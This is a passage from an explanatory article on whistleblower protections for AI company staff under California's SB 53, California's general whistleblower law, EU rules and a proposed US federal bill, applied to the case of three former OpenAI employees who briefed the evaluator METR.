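The Act's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees must have reasonable cause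 for their belief, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

Other rules cover more people or more kinds of wrongdoing:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main recipients of a protected report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees who report suspected violations of law | Public authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act |
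| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | People with information from their work for the company | Competent authorities |

SB 53 does not protect an engineer who works on an ordinary product and notices a danger by chance. California's general whistleblower law may protect her, but only if she reasonably believes the company has broken a law. A contractor who labels training data may have neither protection.

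If an employee covered by SB 53 shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their directors about reports at least every quarter.

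The three former OpenAI employees may still struggle to use these rules. At least two of them worked on safety incidents, so they could well count as covered employees. But METR is a private nonprofit, and neither SB 53 nor California's general law lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. The three would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with a manager who had authority to act, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. Korbak also describes his actions as part of his normal job, not as whistleblowing.

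The EU code similarly does not expressly protect employees who give outside evaluators the information they need. It directs companies not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test their models in good faith, or against people who take information to the authorities. Its indicators of a healthy culture also include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk.

The EU has made reporting to authorities easier. The code's drafters asked for a dedicated channel at the AI Office, and the Commission opened one in November 2025. The Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

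US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would protect employees and contractors nationwide, but it appears not to have become law. It would mainly cover reports to officials, Congress and managers, so an engineer who briefs a private evaluator would still depend largely on what her employer had authorised in writing.
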